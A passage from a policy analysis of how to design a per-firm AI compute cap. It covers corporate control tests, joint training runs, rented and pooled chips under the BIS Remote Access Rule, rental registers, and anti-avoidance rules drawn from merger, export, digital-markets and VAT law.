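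Broadcom's deal with Anthropic shows why a compute regulator should not copy the Basel test directly. Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A bank that lends to both companies should care, because a failure at Anthropic would hurt Broadcom too. But the notes don't let Broadcom train models on the chips, so the regulator need only count the chips against Anthropic, which uses them.

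Dependence matters for a compute cap when it lets one company tell another what to run. Suppose a laboratory has 80,000 chips, and a large developer pays all its bills and can stop at a month's notice. The laboratory will probably accept the developer's research plan even if no contract requires it. The regulator should treat such dependence as evidence in the general control test. To save effort, it could follow the Basel approach and look for dependence only in companies above a minimum size, such as 5 percent of the cap.

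### Acting in concert

Takeover law covers independent investors who cooperate for one purpose. In the United Kingdom, an investor who reaches 30 percent of a listed company's votes normally has to offer to buy everyone else's shares. Three investors could try to avoid this by buying 12 percent each. The UK Takeover Code adds their stakes together, to 36 percent, if they are "acting in concert," which means cooperating to gain control under an agreement or understanding, even an informal one.

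Anthropic's founders cooperate openly in a similar way, through a joint company. Each remaining founder has one vote on how that company uses its 50.1 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so no founder controls Anthropic alone. If the same seven people set up a second laboratory on the same terms, a test applied to each person separately would find no common controller, while a test for people acting in concert would treat the laboratories as sister companies. People can also vote shares without owning them. Rijo found two agreements that let Anthropic's chief executive vote the shares of two charities, and a control test should count such votes for the person who casts them.

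An informal understanding is hard to prove, because two developers may buy similar chips and train similar models after reading the same research. The CFTC reduced this problem for traders by also looking at conduct. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Recent CFTC rule changes that affect hedge and private equity* explains that traders must add up certain positions that follow "substantially identical" strategies. Similar behavior is weaker evidence in AI, where the whole industry uses much the same methods, so a compute regulator needs more specific signs of coordination.

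### When a consortium is one user

Four facts could suggest that several companies are using their compute as one firm:

| Fact | How much weight it deserves |
|---|---|
| One party directs the schedule | Enough alone to count the chips it directs against that party |
| A joint training run | Strong, if the partners will share the result |
| Shared weights | Strong, if each partner may train the model further |
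| Common funding | Weak, unless the money pays for a joint project |

The clearest sign that a company uses the chips is that it decides which jobs run on them. A manager who only divides machine time among the partners by an agreed formula does not direct their research in this sense.

Common funding is the weakest reason to group companies together, because the same investors back many competitors. Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others joined a private purchase of Anthropic shares at the time of the public offering. A rule that grouped all companies with a common investor would put OpenAI and Anthropic together.

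Developers can get around a per-firm cap by training a model together. Suppose three developers each use the full 100,000 chips that the cap allows, and each commits 40,000 of them to a joint training run. The run uses 120,000 chips, more than any of them could lawfully use alone, and each developer receives a copy of the weights. If the regulator counts only the chips each developer contributes to the run, each one's total remains at 100,000, which is within the cap.

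Dividing a joint training run's compute equally among the partners works badly because each partner that shares the model gets the whole benefit of the training, whereas an hour of machine time that one partner uses in a shared data center is not available to the others. The regulator should therefore count a joint run in full against every partner that receives the weights. A developer that uses 60,000 chips for its own work and receives the weights from a 120,000-chip joint run would be counted as having 180,000 chips. This deliberately counts the same chips several times, because the cap is meant to limit what each firm can achieve with compute.

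The partners could still work together within the cap. If three firms each contributed 20,000 chips to a run of 60,000 and used another 40,000 alone, each would be exactly at the cap of 100,000, because the whole run counts toward each firm's total. They would share the cost of the run, but it could not be larger than the cap allows one firm.

Developers might trade models instead of training them together. One could use its whole cap to train a language model while another uses its cap to train a model for scientific research, with both promising to exchange weights afterward. The regulator should treat this as a joint project if the companies agreed on the exchange before or during training. Buying a license to a finished model should not count as a joint project, as long as the buyer had no part in planning the model.

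### Research partnerships and cloud investment

Counting a joint run against every partner could discourage useful research, but it would have little effect on most partnerships, because a firm's count matters only if it comes near the cap. A university that contributes 500 chips to a run of 20,000 would have 20,000 added to its count and still be far below the cap of 100,000. The regulator could also ignore joint runs below 1 percent of the cap, though that figure is a judgment, and many small runs between the same partners should count together. Outside researchers who test a model's safety would not count as partners, since they would have no right to train it further.

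The burden falls mainly on partnerships between developers that are close to the cap. Some of these might be worth having, such as rivals pooling their compute for safety research instead of racing each other. A regulator could approve such projects in advance and give each one a separate compute allowance, with conditions on who may use the results. If approval weren't required, the largest developers could describe almost any joint model as safety research.

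Cloud investment needs little special protection, because an investor that meets the independence conditions can own up to half of a developer without sharing a cap with it. The chips it rents to that developer count against the developer's cap, as they would for any other customer. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own compute needs ahead of Anthropic's, but being able to delay chips does not let a supplier decide what Anthropic trains on them. If an investor can choose which jobs the developer runs, or can take the developer's weights and continue training them, it is using the developer's compute for its own research. The regulator should then count that compute against the investor's cap, however small its stake.

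## Counting rented and pooled compute

If rented chips count against the developer that uses them, somebody has to add up each developer's rentals. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents from it, but not how many the customer rents elsewhere. Whoever drafts the limit therefore has to decide which rentals to count together and identify who can see enough of them to calculate the total.

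The Remote Access Rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is probably the most detailed attempt so far to measure rented AI compute. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

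The rule requires a license, which BIS can grant, when covered companies' access to compute passes a threshold. It is not a per-firm cap, and a French or American developer can rent any number of chips without triggering it.

### How the Remote Access Rule counts rented chips

The companies that supply or hold the chips must get the license, not the company that rents them. A chip seller needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center abroad that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. An operator can also need one long after the chips arrive, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

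National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A data center operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the chips among sites that work together. The rule adds up access across "linked data centers," defined as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole" (quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The link can be digital as well as physical. If an operator gives a covered customer access to 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 800 and the operator needs a license.

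This test depends on how the sites operate, not on who owns them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. That may be sensible compliance, but an operator could also disconnect its sites so that the regulator no longer adds up their compute.

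A US Senate energy bill takes the opposite approach. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), its protections for electricity customers would apply to data centers that together draw at least 20 megawatts, either at one site or at several under common ownership or control. Disconnecting two such sites from each other would not stop them from being counted together. A cap that counts chips against operators should also use common control, but neither approach adds up the compute one customer rents from unrelated operators.

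The rule also covers compute that reaches a company through an intermediary. If a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing, those chips count toward the threshold because the data center is providing compute "for" the Beijing company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS applies the same reasoning to a customer that takes part in training a covered company's model or provides models to one.

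A compute cap should cover training done for another company, but not merely supplying models, since ordinary customers have no say over the chips.

The last step concerns what the supplier knows. US export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and a seller must now collect information about how a data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before going ahead. This is a good model for a cap, and it fits the earlier proposal to count chips against the operator until the operator identifies their user.

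BIS reviews license applications case by case. Data centers that already served covered companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data center whose application is still pending at the deadline. A new compute cap would create the same problem for existing rentals, so it should specify whether a customer may keep using its rented chips while an application is pending.

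One exclusion covers compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content. The operator or supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A drafter should be wary of copying this exclusion, because a firm can switch a chip from recommending videos to training a language model without changing any hardware. A cap on total compute does not need the exclusion, since it limits the firm's chips whatever their purpose.

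### Customers that use most of a data center

An older control covers some rentals below the new threshold. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the same group of countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid the license requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

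According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now interprets this control to also cover a company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center. A primary user is one that uses more than 50 percent of the data center's total compute.

The two controls can give different results. A covered company that rents 400 of a data center's 700 H100s uses only 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold. But it uses 57 percent of the compute, so the older control applies. If it rents 40,000 of a data center's 100,000 chips, its share is only 40 percent, but its compute far exceeds the new threshold.

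A share is a poor measure for a compute cap because an operator can reduce it without taking any chips away from the customer. If the operator of the smaller data center added another 100 chips for other customers, the covered company would still have its 400 chips, but its share would fall to exactly 50 percent and the older control would no longer apply.

A developer's share of a data center's compute could still help when records are poor. If one developer uses more than half of a data center, the regulator could presume that the developer uses all of it unless the operator shows who uses the rest. This would cover data centers that providers build for one developer but also rent to a few small customers.

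### Several customers at one data center

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the Remote Access Rule doesn't make clear whether operators must combine the access of separate covered customers. For example, a data center might rent 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each would have about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they would have about 15.8 million.

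The wording gives some support for combining different companies' access. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS as referring to data centers that supply compute to "companies," and WilmerHale also describes the total as the access that "companies" in the rule's scope receive. But a plural in a legal text can cover a single company, so the wording does not settle the question. Other legal summaries describe the threshold as applying to access by "an entity" or "a company."

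The safe course for operators is to add up the compute of all their covered customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises them to find a way to measure compute across their entire customer base. BIS could still clarify the method of aggregation, which Morrison Foerster calls a key issue for public comments. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

Neither interpretation would work for a per-firm cap. Suppose developer A has two subsidiaries that each rent 500 chips from a provider, and an unrelated developer B also rents 500:

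| Method | Totals the regulator compares with the limit |
|---|---|
| Combine all customers | 1,500 |
| Count each customer separately | 500, 500 and 500 |
| Combine customers in the same group | 1,000 for A and 500 for B |

Under the first method, A's rentals can use up B's allowance. Under the second, A can multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Only the third gives each developer a single total. The Remote Access Rule uses a customer's ultimate parent to decide whether the customer is covered, but apparently not to decide whether two customers count as one. A cap has to use the ultimate parent for both decisions.

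### One customer at ten data centers

The second gap arises when a company divides its rentals among operators. The rule measures access at one data center or across linked ones, but it does not appear to add up what the same customer rents from unlinked data centers.

A covered company could therefore rent 757 H100s from each of ten operators. At each data center it would have:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 TPP

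This is just below the threshold of 12 million TPP. Across all ten contracts, the company would have 7,570 chips and about 120 million TPP, ten times the threshold, without crossing it under any single contract. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $133 million a year, and a company able to pay that could easily handle the extra work of managing ten contracts.

The older control makes this harder, but doesn't prevent it. The company must not use more than half of any data center, so each data center it uses must have at least 1,514 H100s or the equivalent. That rules out small sites built just for this customer, but plenty of commercial data centers are larger.

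The ten data centers have to be separate. If the company rented through ten resellers that all used the same building, the chips would count together because the rule covers indirect access. But the data centers might not need different owners. The rule links sites by their networks, so one operator with ten disconnected sites could apparently offer 757 chips at each.

The rule lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a license for specified items and recipients, so BIS could respond to such an arrangement by sending a notice to each of the ten operators. But it would first have to detect the pattern, and each operator would see only a customer with 757 chips.

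A cap on how much each provider may rent to one customer would have the same problem. With a limit of *T* chips per provider, a customer using *n* unrelated providers could rent up to *n* × *T* chips. Lowering *T* would make evasion less convenient, but it would also prevent an honest developer from renting all its chips in one place.

### Whether scattered chips can train one model

The ten rentals would be most valuable if the company could use them as one large cluster. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and combine their results after every step, so they need very fast connections between them.

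Training a model across several sites can leave chips idle while the sites exchange data. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 112 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange a full set of updates after every step, the chips are idle about 92 percent of the time. If the sites exchange updates only every 100 steps, that falls to about 10 percent.

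Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Google DeepMind's method, DiLoCo, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In January 2025, DeepMind researchers published Streaming DiLoCo, a version that sends the updates in parts while training continues. They reported that, in tests on models with billions of parameters, it cut the required bandwidth by about a factor of 100 while producing models of similar quality. A Google study that March tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that it performed better relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

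Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread out. Most of the chips generate attempts and need only occasional copies of the updated model. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it trained this way on computers around the world. Sending out a new copy took about 14 minutes on average, but the computers could keep working with an older copy while they waited.

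In 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B trained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is large for a run without a central cluster, but the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53 is about 200 times as high.

If each of the 7,570 rented H100s performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would complete about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 55 times the Covenant run. Losing 10 percent of the time to communication would still leave about 2.4 × 10^25. Covenant-72B isn't proof that training works equally well at that scale, and ten rented sites could have worse connections or more failures than one site. But a drafter shouldn't rely on distance to prevent ten large rentals from being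 used together.

Joining the sites could also change their legal status. If the customer connects ten rented clusters to train one model, BIS might argue that the clusters are linked data centers because they share a workload. The operators could respond that their facilities do not work as a "unified whole" just because a tenant sends data between them. Even if BIS won that argument, it would have trouble showing that an operator knew about the other nine clusters.

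A per-firm cap should count the chips a developer rents, whether or not the developer connects them. A developer can divide much of its work outside big training runs among separate sites, so it could benefit from scattered chips without using them for distributed training.

### Making the limit follow the customer

Closing the second gap requires providers to identify which group each customer belongs to, the regulator to add up each group's rentals, and the limit to apply to that total.

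The Remote Access Rule already requires much of the first step. Data centers must check whether each customer has direct or indirect owners or controllers in the listed countries. BIS explains that companies might otherwise escape the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs," as quoted in National Law Review. Holland & Knight reads the provision as requiring providers to look at control as well as ownership.

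Certain BIS licenses for chip exports to China also require the recipient to screen its users and prevent unauthorized remote access, under conditions set out in the Federal Register.

These checks identify customers that the rules restrict, but they may not reveal that two permitted customers belong to the same firm. Two start-ups could each truthfully show that they have no Chinese owner while both belong to the same American developer. Under a cap, every large customer should have to name its ultimate parent, using the cap's definition of a group. The provider would have to record the answer before starting a new rental, and the customer would have to report any later change.

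The second step is a register of large rentals. The monthly reports that BIS requires for certain chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could serve as a template. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A rental register would also need start and end dates, the data center's location, and whether the customer may pass the chips on to others.

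Resellers could make the register count chips twice. If a data center rents 20,000 chips to a reseller, which rents all of them to a developer, the two rentals will be reported as 40,000 chips. Each reseller should report where its chips come from so that the regulator can match the two entries. The 20,000 chips would then count toward the developer's limit, and only chips the reseller had not rented out would count toward the reseller's.

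Pooled capacity also needs a clear measure. A cloud contract may let a customer draw on a pool of 5,000 chips while guaranteeing it only 500. Counting the whole pool against every customer with access would count the same chips many times, while averaging each customer's use would hide short peaks. It would be reasonable to count either the chips a customer has reserved or its peak use in each short reporting period, whichever is greater. The contract should set a maximum on the customer's use so that neither side exceeds the cap by accident.

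The register can leave out small rentals. Under a cap of 100,000 chips, providers could report customers that rent at least 100. A developer would then need 1,011 providers, each renting it 99 chips, to hide 100,000. With a reporting threshold of 10,000, it would need only 11 providers. Each provider should apply the threshold to the combined rentals of a customer's whole corporate group, because a developer could otherwise split its order among subsidiaries.

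For the third step, the regulator has to check the developer's total before a provider starts a large rental. Suppose a developer owns 40,000 chips, rents 35,000 from one provider and asks another for 40,000. The second provider would submit the request, and the regulator would reject it because the total of 115,000 would exceed the limit of 100,000. If the developer asked for 25,000 instead, the regulator could reserve that amount while the parties completed the contract. Without a reservation, two providers could each get approval to supply the last 25,000 chips under the limit.

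The regulator would also need to verify what customers and providers report, which it could do by comparing the register with chip sales, each data center's capacity and the providers' bills. A developer could still evade its limit by concealing its ultimate parent, so the regulator would need to be able to penalize false reports and investigate shell companies.

### Privacy and competition

A register of large rentals would contain valuable business information. If a developer suddenly reserved 50,000 chips, its rivals could guess when it planned a major training run. Cloud companies would be especially interested in the data because several of them develop their own models while renting chips to competitors.

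Providers could use a shared register of compute rentals to coordinate prices. A cloud company that could see how much each customer rented elsewhere would know which customers had few alternatives and whether a rival had spare capacity. All providers should therefore report to the same regulator without being able to read each other's entries. The regulator could tell a provider only whether a proposed rental is allowed.

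Even yes-or-no answers could let a provider work out how much room a competitor had left under its limit, by asking about 30,000 chips, then 20,000, then 25,000. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the customer's consent to each request and limiting repeated ones. Any public statistics should combine data from many firms and come out after a delay.

The regulator can count chips without seeing the customer's code, training data or conversations. Restricting the register to large rentals would also keep most individuals and small companies off it. But customers would still have to reveal their owners, and contracts or privacy laws might prevent a foreign provider from sharing this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give data centers the information that the Remote Access Rule requires.

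These duties would probably burden small providers more than large ones. A large cloud company can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of customers. A small one may turn away a start-up with complicated foreign ownership because checking it would cost more than the rental would earn. The government could reduce this burden by verifying ownership once and issuing each group an identifier that every provider accepts.

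Still, a system that counts each customer's compute across all providers may harm competition less than a strict limit on each provider, because a developer could choose one provider or several without changing its total allowance.

### Whether BIS has authority over rentals

The Remote Access Rule may face a legal challenge because it departs from BIS's long-held position on cloud computing. In 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

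BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its power to restrict foreign access to chips through cloud services but has not become law. WilmerHale argues that, in supporting the bill, BIS apparently assumed new legislation was necessary, and considers it unclear whether existing law authorizes every part of the rule.

BIS can argue that it is still regulating hardware. Its rules already restrict what people may do with exported chips, and it treats renting them to a covered company above the threshold as a change in their use. This argument seems stronger when a seller ships new chips to a data center it knows will serve such companies. It is harder to accept when the chips are already installed and the only change is who can log in.

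The 90-day deadline for existing data centers adds to the uncertainty. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the required licenses would lift. BIS also applies its reading of the 2023 control to past rentals and has told companies that violated the control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable."

A legislature that adopts a compute cap can avoid this dispute by expressly covering the supply of compute as a service. The cap should also cover domestic data centers, which the Remote Access Rule does not reach because it is an export control. A Chinese company could rent 100,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, and a cap with the same limitation would exclude every rental from a US data center.

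## Stopping restructurings made to escape the cap

Once a cap defines which companies count as one group, developers can look for the smallest change that puts them outside the definition. Suppose a developer owns 12 percent of a laboratory and pays most of its costs. The two share a cap under the presumption proposed for stakes between 10 and 50 percent. The developer can escape the presumption by selling 3 percent of the laboratory to a friendly fund, and still pay most of the costs. The general control test may still put the two companies under one cap, but only after an investigation.

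If the regulator amended the definition after each new arrangement, it would always be late. The Federal Reserve adopted its rule two years after Deutsche Bank changed the status of Taunus, and it gave foreign banks until 2016 to comply. Farms turned to partnerships once limits applied to each person. US merger agencies have the same problem, and Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* describes their interest in new rules for "novel" deals that companies may structure to avoid review. Other laws deal with restructuring in four ways that don't depend on predicting the next arrangement.

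### Adding up linked steps

The EU Merger Regulation covers only deals above certain sales thresholds, so a seller could try to stay below them by selling a business in pieces. Article 5(2) treats transactions between the same parties within two years as one, dated to the last of them. If a company sells a rival three divisions over 18 months, each with yearly EU sales of €100 million, the European Commission treats them as one business with sales of €300 million, which exceeds the €250 million threshold for individual companies in a deal.

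The Commission only has to show who the parties were and when the transactions took place, which leaves little to dispute in court. Intent is irrelevant, so a seller with innocent reasons for selling in stages gets the same treatment as one that wanted to avoid review.

A seller can avoid the rule by waiting 25 months or by selling each piece to a different buyer. The second method would be a bigger problem under a compute cap. A developer could transfer 20,000 chips to each of five new companies, and a rule about "the same parties" would not add the transfers together. A compute cap should add up everything that one group transfers, whoever receives it.

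### Looking through the form of a deal

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the government of large deals and wait before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against evading this duty, *§ 801.90* (2010), disregards any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the act and applies the law to the substance of the deal.

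One of the rule's examples is a chain of 20 hardware stores, each a separate company. The owner sells them all to one buyer under five contracts worth $12 million each, completed on five successive days. No single contract reaches the $50 million threshold, but the rule treats the five as one $60 million sale. In another example, a company sets up a subsidiary with $3,000 in assets and sells half of it to a partner for $1,500. The company and the partner then each put more than $50 million into it. Under a compute cap, the equivalent would be to sell half of an empty subsidiary and add the chips afterward.

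US foreign-investment rules contain nearly the same clause. In the example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, a foreign company gives money to an American, who informally agrees to buy a US business on its behalf.

FTC staff judge a structure's purpose by asking whether the benefit that motivated it came from avoiding or delaying the filing. This is easier to check than what the companies were thinking, which the word "purpose" suggests the government has to prove. If the benefit came from avoiding or delaying the filing, a good business reason is no defense. If it came from elsewhere, such as an unrelated tax saving, the structure is not an avoidance device, even if it also removes the need to file.

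An intent test would probably clear xAI's chip leases from Valor, because the lenders wanted the chips as security and no cap existed. Regulators should still count the chips toward xAI's compute cap, and consider intent only when setting penalties.

### Canon's purchase of Toshiba Medical Systems

The best-known case of a staged deal began with an accounting scandal. In 2015 Toshiba revealed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To repair its accounts it had to sell its medical-imaging subsidiary by March 31, 2016, but merger reviews in several countries would have taken longer. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Failure to Comply with the Premerger Notification* (2019) describes how Toshiba and the buyer, Canon, got around this:

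1. Toshiba replaced the subsidiary's shares with 20 voting shares, one share without a vote, and options to acquire about 135 million new voting shares.
2. On March 17, 2016, a newly created company called MS Holding bought the 20 voting shares for about $900.
3. On the same day, Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the nonvoting share and the options. It could not get the money back even if a regulator blocked the deal.
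4. In December, after the reviews, Canon exercised the options for about one dollar, and the subsidiary bought back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price.

MS Holding, a company founded with about $300, held all the votes in a business worth $6.1 billion for nine months. A test based only on votes would have treated it as the owner. The Department of Justice argued that Canon was the real owner from March, because Canon stood to gain or lose from the business while MS Holding would receive the same amount however the business performed. Canon had also helped choose MS Holding's principals and commented on its name. MS Holding paid out only a small part of the business's profits, whereas an independent owner expecting a fixed price would have taken out as much cash as it could.

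The complaint sought at least $6.36 million from each company. The companies settled for $2.5 million each, a total of $5 million or about 0.08 percent of the purchase price, and agreed to set up compliance programs. According to its notice of the settlement, the government reduced the penalty because the companies were willing to avoid a trial.

The European Commission fined Canon €28 million, about 0.5 percent of the purchase price. Canon challenged the fine, arguing that it had not gained control until after the Commission approved the deal. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument because the first step had already contributed to the change of control (*The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon*, 2022). The Commission has to show that the steps form a single deal by examining whether the companies would have agreed to each one separately. It does not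 have to show that the companies meant to evade review, and negligence is enough for a fine under the Merger Regulation.

The Commission cleared Canon's acquisition without conditions in September 2016, but Canon still lost because it had acted too early (Hengeler Mueller, 2022). White & Case lawyers Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022) conclude in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* that EU law forbids such structures unless the Commission expressly allows them.

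A developer could try the same thing if it expected the cap to rise. It could pay in full for options on 60,000 chips and let an interim company hold and run the chips until the higher limit took effect. Under the court's approach, the payment would count as part of the acquisition, so the developer could not claim that the acquisition had not yet begun.

### What a substance rule cannot reach

Examining the substance of an arrangement does not catch one that is lawful in substance. FTC staff give the example of a buyer that deliberately buys few enough shares to stay below the threshold, which is not a violation because the buyer really did buy less. Similarly, a developer that stops at 99,000 chips because the cap is 100,000 has complied.

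The line is harder to draw when a firm stays under a threshold by moving part of the price elsewhere. In 2024 the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million, just below the $119.5 million filing threshold, and agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. According to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*, the seller had valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million and sent the two term sheets together as parts of one deal. Edwards later told another company that the price was "below the threshold!" and that this was "Intentional." In July 2026 the FTC announced penalties of $12 million, the largest ever for failing to file. The companies denied wrongdoing.

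Few companies will put their intentions in writing so clearly again. If a company refused to settle, the government would also have to prove its case. Mondaq's *The FTC's Record $12 Million HSR Penalty* points out that every avoidance case under the HSR Act has ended in a settlement, so no court has tested the FTC's interpretation.

Another limit is that neither a nonexclusive license nor hiring staff requires an HSR filing. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, a maker of AI chips, and hired its founder and most of its chip designers. Two senators wrote that the deal seemed designed to escape antitrust scrutiny, while Nvidia replied that it "did not acquire Groq," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*.

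HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) argues that the rule should not cover the deal. Groq still operates and can license its technology to others, nobody held shares on Nvidia's behalf, and no later step will change who owns what. The firm adds that companies have no duty to arrange a deal so that they must report it, much as taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. This seems right for Groq on the known facts. It also means that an anti-avoidance clause cannot repair a definition that is too narrow. If a compute cap covered only chips a developer owns, a genuine rental would still escape it, because the clause looks at a deal's substance and the deal would be a rental in substance as well as form.

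### Banning the split itself

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers," the companies behind the largest online platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The act counts companies under common control as one, so setting up another subsidiary doesn't help a company avoid these thresholds. But a company could divide a service with 60 million users into two services with 30 million each, putting both below the user threshold.

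Article 13 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services by contract, technology or any other means to get below the thresholds for gatekeeper status (quoted in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). If the Commission suspects such a split, it can demand any information it needs to decide whether one has occurred. It can also designate the company as a gatekeeper even if the split goes ahead, so the company gains nothing by splitting.

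The ban applies only if the company split in order to circumvent the thresholds. The Commission has to show that intent, although its power to demand documents makes this easier. No court appears to have ruled on the ban yet. In 2024 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lost a court challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper, but that case was about whether it had rebutted the presumption, not about splitting.

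A compute cap could copy the list of verbs and the power to demand information. Splitting up to escape the cap would then itself be a violation, so a developer that did it would risk a penalty as well as losing the extra chips. The regulator would still need a rule for counting the chips of a company that split for another reason.

### Letting an official treat several businesses as one

British tax law has a rule against dividing a business to stay under a tax threshold. A business must charge value-added tax (VAT) once its yearly taxable sales pass a threshold, which the government set at £90,000 in 2024. Suppose a man sells £80,000 of drinks a year in a pub and his wife sells £60,000 of meals there as a separate business. Neither has to charge VAT, but a single owner of both businesses would, because their combined sales are £140,000.

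Under the Value Added Tax Act 1994, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), can direct that the two count as one taxable person. To decide whether the separation is artificial, it looks at three kinds of links:

| Links | What HMRC looks for | What a compute regulator could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | One business supports the other, or they share the proceeds | One company pays most of the other's costs |
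| Economic | They pursue the same aim or serve the same customers | Both companies' work goes into the same models |
| Organizational | They share managers, staff, premises or equipment | They share researchers, code or the system that schedules jobs |

When Parliament created this power in 1986, HMRC's predecessor had to show that avoiding VAT registration was one of the main reasons for the separation. Parliament dropped that condition in 1997, so the couple's reasons no longer matter if the links between the businesses are close enough.

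The burden of proof also favors the authority. A business owner can appeal, but the tribunal may overturn the direction only if HMRC could not reasonably have concluded that there were grounds for it. Some owners have still won. The power is wide, but a direction applies only from the day HMRC issues it or later, so the owners keep the tax they saved before then. HMRC can claim earlier tax only by showing that there was really one business all along.

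This is the best of the four models for counting chips, because it needs no proof of intent and can cover companies with no common owner. It needs two changes. Because a direction is not retroactive, the freeze on adding chips, proposed earlier for appeals, should start as soon as an investigation opens. A tribunal should also examine the evidence for itself, because an error could force an AI company to switch off thousands of chips, whereas an error about a pub costs its owners some tax.

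### Clauses for a compute cap

The regulator needs a power like HMRC's as a last resort. It would first have to use contracts, payments and staff records to show that the companies are closely linked, and the companies would then have to prove that they make decisions independently. Four narrower clauses would reduce how often it had to use this power.

The first measure is a look-back period. If a group transfers chips to another company or gives up their use, those chips would still count toward the group's cap for two years, unless the transfer qualifies as a real divestment. The regulator would add up all transfers in that period, so five transfers of 20,000 chips each would count as one of 100,000. The two-year period matches the EU merger rule, but nobody has tested a look-back period for chips.

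Second, the regulator should count chips throughout the year rather than on a single day. If it counted only on December 31, a developer with 150,000 chips could sell 50,000 on December 30 and buy them back on January 2. Its count would be 100,000, while its average for the year would be almost 150,000. A yearly average can hide months above the cap, so under a hardware cap the regulator should use the highest daily total in each month. It could approve short overlaps in advance, because a developer replacing 20,000 old chips may need both the old and new ones installed for a few weeks. A FLOP cap avoids the problem, because it adds up use over the whole period.

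Third, a group that uses more than 80 percent of its cap should give 30 days' notice before it spins off a company or transfers more than 1 percent of the cap. During that time, it should not complete the transfer or make a nonrefundable payment. The percentages are judgments, but the notice period has a precedent. Davis Polk reports that Edwards must now give the FTC at least 30 days' notice before buying companies in the same field. Early notice lets a regulator object while the parties can still change the deal. In November 2025, the FTC warned the drug company Novo Nordisk about its plan to pay $6 billion for a competitor before filing, and another company bought the competitor instead.

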